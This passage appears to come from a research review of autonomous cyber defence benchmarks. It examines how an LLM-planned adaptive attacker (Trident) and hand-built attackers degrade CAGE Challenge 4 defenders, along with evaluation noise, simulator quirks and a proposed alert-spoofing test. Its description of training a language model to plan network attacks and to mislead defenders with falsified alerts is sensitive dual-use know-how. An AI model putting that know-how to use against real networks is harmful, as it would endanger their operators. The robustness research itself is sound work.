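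KEEP's design ensures that its calculation gives the same result for every ordering of the hosts, so an opponent cannot change the result by reordering them. It offers no similar guarantee about an attacker's behaviour. In *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026), an adaptive attacker worsened the returns of four leading CAGE Challenge 4 defenders by an average of 628 per cent.

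## Adaptive attackers against the CAGE Challenge 4 defenders

The 628 per cent figure is an average over four teams of defenders, each trained against the scripted attacker in CAGE Challenge 4. Whether this figure is evidence that the defenders are fragile depends on how the benchmark works and how much of the damage a simpler attacker could have done.

### The network and its scripted attacker

CAGE Challenge 4 simulates a military organisation with four networks. Two are deployed in the field, each with a restricted zone and an operational zone that traffic can reach only through the restricted one. The headquarters network has public, admin and office zones. The fourth network belongs to a contractor, and the attacker starts there because no defender watches it. There are five defenders. Four each watch one zone in the deployed networks, and the fifth watches the whole headquarters network.

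An episode moves from a planning phase to two missions. According to *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025), each phase has its own limits on communication between zones, and some operational zones are isolated during an active mission. Throughout the episode, simulated users work on the hosts, which sometimes raises false alerts. Occasionally a user falls for a phishing message and gives the attacker access to a random host, so the attacker can appear in a zone without having crossed its boundary.

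A defender needs five steps to restore a host, three to use Remove, and two to use Analyse or place a decoy. The attacker needs four steps to exploit a service. The defending team loses points when users cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes an action that disrupts a service. A team that does nothing averages −6,593 against the scripted attacker, while the winning entry scored −114.

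The scripted attacker tracks its progress on each known host, from discovery to full control. It picks a host, then draws its next action from fixed probabilities for that host's stage of the attack. Even with full control of a host, it often searches for more hosts instead of disrupting services.

None of the four teams that finished ahead of KEEP, the graph-based defender, released code or trained policies, so later papers have mostly used KEEP and H-MARL as baselines. H-MARL came out after the competition. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* describes how it splits a defender's work into sub-tasks and trains a separate policy for each. A master policy chooses which of these policies acts. The master policy follows a rule based on expert knowledge in the Expert version and is learned in the Meta version. H-MARL also keeps a record of each alert on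 a host until a defender takes a recovery action there. The Expert version scored −129.53, which would have placed it third in the competition.

### Trained against one attacker, tested against another

*SoK*, the 2026 review of pitfalls, examined 66 papers that apply deep reinforcement learning to security. It found that 23 did not effectively address changes in the task over time, and another 13 addressed only some of them. The most common omission was ignoring changes in other parties' behaviour, for example by using an attacker that never changes. The review excluded multi-agent work, but the CAGE Challenge 4 leaderboard also ranks teams against one fixed attacker.

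Its case study used a single defender on a fast version of the CAGE Challenge 2 network. The researchers trained defenders against the B-line attacker, the Meander attacker or a mixture of both, then tested them against each.

| Training attacker | Return against B-line | Return against Meander | Return against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 | −61.4 |
| Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 | −70.2 |
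| Mixture | −40.2 | −79.2 | −60.2 |

The review recommends training against varied attackers, partly because the defender trained on a mixture of attackers did better than each specialist against the other specialist's attacker. But on the mixed test, it led the B-line specialist by only 1.2 points, well within the margin of error, and its worst result (−79.2) was no better than the Meander specialist's worst (−79.0).

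Changing who acted first did similar damage. One defender had trained in a simulator that always let it act before the attacker. When the attacker went first with the same strategy, the defender's return fell from −17.2 to −72.7.

### An attacker planned by a language model

Trident, which Masukawa and colleagues published in August 2026, replaces the fixed attacker with one that learns from its results. It works in the following steps:

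1. A language model condenses the log of an earlier simulated attack into a summary.
2. A second language model, the planner, reads the summary and proposes a strategy for a whole episode.
3. A third model turns the strategy into a program that replaces the scripted attacker's rules for choosing hosts and actions.
4. The program runs against a team of defenders whose policies are frozen.
5. The attacker earns points for progress, such as taking control of a host or disrupting a service, and loses points for failed attempts.
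6. Training makes the planner more likely to propose strategies that scored better than its other proposals for the same summary.

The planner, a 7-billion-parameter model that is small by current standards, is the only component that learns. Masukawa and colleagues trained a separate planner against each defending team and tested it on 500 episodes held out from training. For comparison, they tested the same planner without training and a conventional attacker trained with PPO, which chose one action at a time from numerical observations. The table gives the defenders' average returns.

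| Defenders | Scripted attacker | Conventional learned attacker | Untrained planner | Trained planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KEEP, retrained | −202 | −311 | −499 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −598 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −1,701 | −2,242 |
| PPO defenders that learn separately | −171 | −262 | −436 | −1,717 |
| Average increase in loss | | 36% | 183% | 628% |

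The 628 per cent is the mean of four percentages, which ranged from 138 for the weaker version of H-MARL to 930 for KEEP. When a defender loses few points to the scripted attacker, the same number of extra points lost is a larger percentage increase. The total of the four losses rose by 376 per cent. This is still a severe drop in performance, but KEEP's score of −2,084 is far better than the −6,593 that a team scores by doing nothing against the scripted attacker.

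The average for the conventional attacker is also misleading. This attacker did much less damage than the scripted attacker to the weaker version of H-MARL, which pulls the average down. It raised the other three teams' losses by an average of 71 per cent.

Masukawa and colleagues repeated the comparison in CyberWheel, another simulator, against a single defender whose return is normally positive. The conventional attacker did better there, cutting the defender's return from 4,575 to −66, while the trained planner cut it to 36. The language model's advantage may therefore depend on how hard it is to learn CAGE Challenge 4 one action at a time.

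### Accurate alerts, more damage

Trident's attacker influences alerts only through its actions on the network and does not falsify observations. The simulator generates every alert in the usual way. In CAGE Challenge 4, the planner learned to concentrate on hosts where it already had access, which would be worthwhile even on an undefended network. This is ordinary attack behaviour rather than deception by the test used for Meijer's attacker.

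The planner's reward also gives it little incentive to deceive the defenders. It earns nothing for provoking an unnecessary Restore and loses points for failed attempts, which would discourage many noisy feints. It might still learn to mislead the defenders if that helped it take over more hosts, but Masukawa and colleagues do not report this.

Trident therefore tests robustness more broadly than a spoofing experiment does. It shows that the defenders' returns can collapse even when their sensors work as designed. The H-MARL paper reports that its defenders generalise across various attacker behaviours, but Trident's result limits that claim to attackers like those the H-MARL paper tested.

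### The same damage without training

Rice and colleagues built a stronger attacker by hand. They kept the scripted attacker's actions but changed how often it takes each one. Their attacker gains full control faster, spends less time looking for new hosts, and often returns to hosts it already controls to disrupt their services.

Against this hand-built attacker, the released version of KEEP scored −1,116, compared with −187 against the scripted attacker. H-MARL Expert's score fell from −136 to −843, almost the same as its score against Trident. It averaged −883 over six repeated evaluations, so Trident's training did no visible additional damage to this team.

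Adaptation may explain more of KEEP's losses. KEEP lost 928 extra points to the hand-built attacker, about half the 1,881 extra points it lost to Trident. Some of the difference may come from the defenders, because Masukawa and colleagues retrained KEEP while Rice and colleagues tested the released policy. A fair comparison would run both attackers against the same copy.

Most of the damage to H-MARL, and perhaps half of the damage to KEEP, therefore did not require adapting the attack to the particular defender. The untrained planner nearly tripled the average loss, which also suggests this. However, Rice and colleagues specified their attacker through the same choices that Trident's planner controls, and Trident's published results may have guided those choices. Automated search is still useful for finding such weaknesses, even when a person can reproduce the resulting attack with a few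 changes.

### Fragile defenders or a more efficient attacker

A stronger attacker lowers any defender's return, so a large drop doesn't prove that the defender's policy is brittle. Rice and colleagues' intermediate attackers help distinguish the effect of a stronger attacker from that of a brittle policy. When the researchers changed only the attacker's choice of actions, KEEP's return fell to −317. It fell further, to −1,116, as they strengthened the attacker's preference for hosts it already controlled, because KEEP lost more from compromises it had failed to remove.

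They also tested a simple rule that reads the simulator's true state and restores any compromised host. Their published figures imply a return of about −275 for this rule against the hand-built attacker. A defender with perfect information could therefore have avoided three quarters of KEEP's loss, even against this more efficient attacker. Real defenders never have such information, but the gap shows how much a defender's return depends on finding compromised hosts quickly. The scripted attacker made poor use of the hosts it held, which partly hid this weakness.

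Unfamiliar behaviour alone did not cause the collapse. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP against eight other hand-written attackers from Trident's collection. KEEP scored better against seven of them than against the scripted attacker, and only 18 points worse against the eighth. A developer who had tested KEEP against only those eight would have concluded that it was robust.

Training KEEP further against the hand-built attacker helped only a little. Three runs starting from the released policy improved its average return by 26, 72 and 109 points, out of a loss of more than 1,100. When Rice and colleagues used a weaker version of the attacker for both training and testing, one run gained 70 points, but the other two lost 52 and 124. Longer training or a mixture of attackers might work better. These runs show that one successful retraining is not enough evidence that a method makes defenders more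 robust.

### Noise from the defender's own choices

KEEP and H-MARL sample their actions from probability distributions, so the same team can score differently in the same episode. The challenge's evaluation script fixes the random numbers that generate the network but not those the policy uses. Rice and colleagues ran KEEP four times on the same 100 episodes and found that KEEP's random choices accounted for 88.9 per cent of the variation in episode scores. The interval around this estimate is wide, from 71.6 to 99.8 per cent, because a few episodes varied far more than the rest.

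Scores are much noisier against a strong attacker. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of 6.3 points against the scripted attacker and 32.4 against the hand-built one. The difference between two separate evaluations against the hand-built attacker has a standard error of √2 × 32.4, or about 46 points, so a difference of less than about 90 points could easily be chance. Reducing that margin to 20 points would take about 2,000 episodes for each defender.

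Noise on this scale cannot explain KEEP's fall from −187 to −1,116, but it could easily account for a claimed improvement of 50 points against a strong attacker, or for the 4.65 points between first and second place on the leaderboard. The differences between KEEP's training runs, described earlier, add further variation. According to *SoK*, 44 of the 66 papers it reviewed did not properly analyse this second kind of variation. *SoK* recommends training at least five policies, and 20 or more for stronger claims.

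How the policy chooses its actions matters even more. KEEP scored −187 when it sampled actions and −552 when it always took the most probable one. If researchers don't report which method they used, their published score could be off by a factor of three.

### An unlisted charge for restoring

The reward tables in the challenge's documentation do not list the one-point penalty for each Restore. Against the scripted attacker, KEEP uses Restore 77 times per episode, which accounts for 41 per cent of its loss. H-MARL uses it 37 times, and those 40 fewer penalty points make up most of its 51-point lead over KEEP.

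The charge also distorts percentage losses in performance, because it makes up a larger share of the loss against a weak attacker than against a strong one. The table below shows the published scores with the charge removed.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Loss to the scripted attacker | 187 | 136 |
| Loss to the hand-built attacker | 1,116 | 843 |
| Increase | 496% | 518% |
| Loss to the scripted attacker, without the charge | 110 | 99 |
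| Loss to the hand-built attacker, without the charge | 1,042 | 802 |
| Increase, without the charge | about 850% | about 710% |

H-MARL appears slightly less robust than KEEP with the charge included, but more robust without it. Both calculations are valid, since reinstalling a host does have a downside, but a ranking by percentage can depend on a charge that many readers do not know about. Reporting the increase in points and the number of Restores avoids this problem.

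### Commands that the simulator drops

If a defender sends a new command while its previous action is still running, the simulator discards the command without an error but still deducts a point if the command was a Restore. The documented observation does not show whether the defender is busy, so a policy that relies on that observation has to keep track of its own actions.

KEEP and H-MARL avoid the problem because code around each policy checks whether the defender is busy. When Rice and colleagues switched this check off, KEEP lost another 100 points per episode and H-MARL another 146. H-MARL's defenders carried out the same actions as before, so all 146 points came from penalties for Restores that never ran. Without the checks, the two teams would have been less than 5 points apart.

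The dropped commands also make action counts unreliable. Silva's 311 to 430 Restores per episode, for example, would occupy 62 to 86 per cent of the team's time if all were completed, at five steps each. This is possible, but the simulator may have discarded some of the commands.

An attacker can lose commands in the same way. The scripted attacker checks whether it is busy, and Trident keeps most of that attacker's code. A conventional learned attacker without this check would receive rewards that did not match the actions it had chosen. This might have contributed to the weak result in CAGE Challenge 4, although nobody has tested it.

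This can greatly affect experiments with defences. Rice and colleagues added a supervisor that read the true state and ordered Restores on compromised hosts. When it sent orders immediately, it recovered 49 per cent of the loss that the hand-built attacker had added for KEEP but only 14 per cent for H-MARL. They initially concluded that H-MARL was harder to direct, but most of the difference disappeared when the supervisor waited until each defender was free. Recovery then rose to 67 per cent for KEEP and 59 per cent for H-MARL. A filter that corrects spoofed alerts by overriding the policy could appear ineffective for the same reason.

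### Adding spoofing to the benchmark

CAGE Challenge 4 already produces false alerts, but nobody chooses where they appear. A spoofing test would need a component between the simulator and the defenders that can change alerts and messages without changing the network. The test should set separate limits on how many alert flags an attacker can hide, how many it can falsely raise, and how many bits of false messages it can send through a captured defender.

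The limit on false alerts would have to allow for how unreliable the evidence already is. In runs with the hand-built attacker, Rice and colleagues kept a list of every host with an alert that no recovery action had yet cleared. On average, the list contained 35 per cent of the defended hosts. Only 28 per cent of the listed hosts were compromised, compared with 20 per cent of all defended hosts. By these figures, a compromised host was only about 1.5 times as likely to be on the list as a clean one, far below the factor of 20 in the example at the start. A few extra random alerts might therefore do little harm, so the test should compare chosen false alerts with the same number of random ones.

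The test would also have to keep the effect of false readings apart from that of a better attack. One way is to run every team under four conditions:

| | Accurate observations | Falsified observations |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted attacker | Normal score | Effect of spoofing alone |
| Stronger attacker | Effect of its behaviour alone | Combined effect |

If the stronger attacker lowers the defenders' score by 900 points, spoofing lowers it by 100, and the two together lower it by 1,500, the extra 500 points come from the combination. That would happen, for example, if the attacker hid alerts on the hosts it was using to disrupt services. To mislead the defenders through its behaviour while the alerts stay accurate, the attacker would need a reward for wasting their time, which Trident's does not include. It would be useful to compare this attacker with one that produces the same amount of random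 activity, as with FARLAND's deceptive attacker.

False alerts could hurt the defenders' performance here because Restore takes so long. One unnecessary Restore every five steps would occupy a defender for the whole episode and add 100 points in penalties, more than half of KEEP's normal loss. A forged alert could affect H-MARL for longer because its memory keeps the alert until a recovery action clears it. KEEP and H-MARL might therefore fail in different ways, and the total return alone would not show why.

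The benchmark's own records are not detailed enough to find out. They include the actions that ran and what the defenders observed, but not the network's true state, the reward at each step or the commands the simulator dropped. A spoofing test would have to record all of these, along with the observations before and after tampering.

It would also have to judge each Restore against the true state. Rice and colleagues did this in their tests against the scripted attacker and found that 46 per cent of KEEP's Restores were correct. When they instead counted a Restore as correct if an earlier alert had named the host, the figure rose to 72 per cent. The second method would fail under spoofing, because it would count every Restore that a forged alert provoked as correct.
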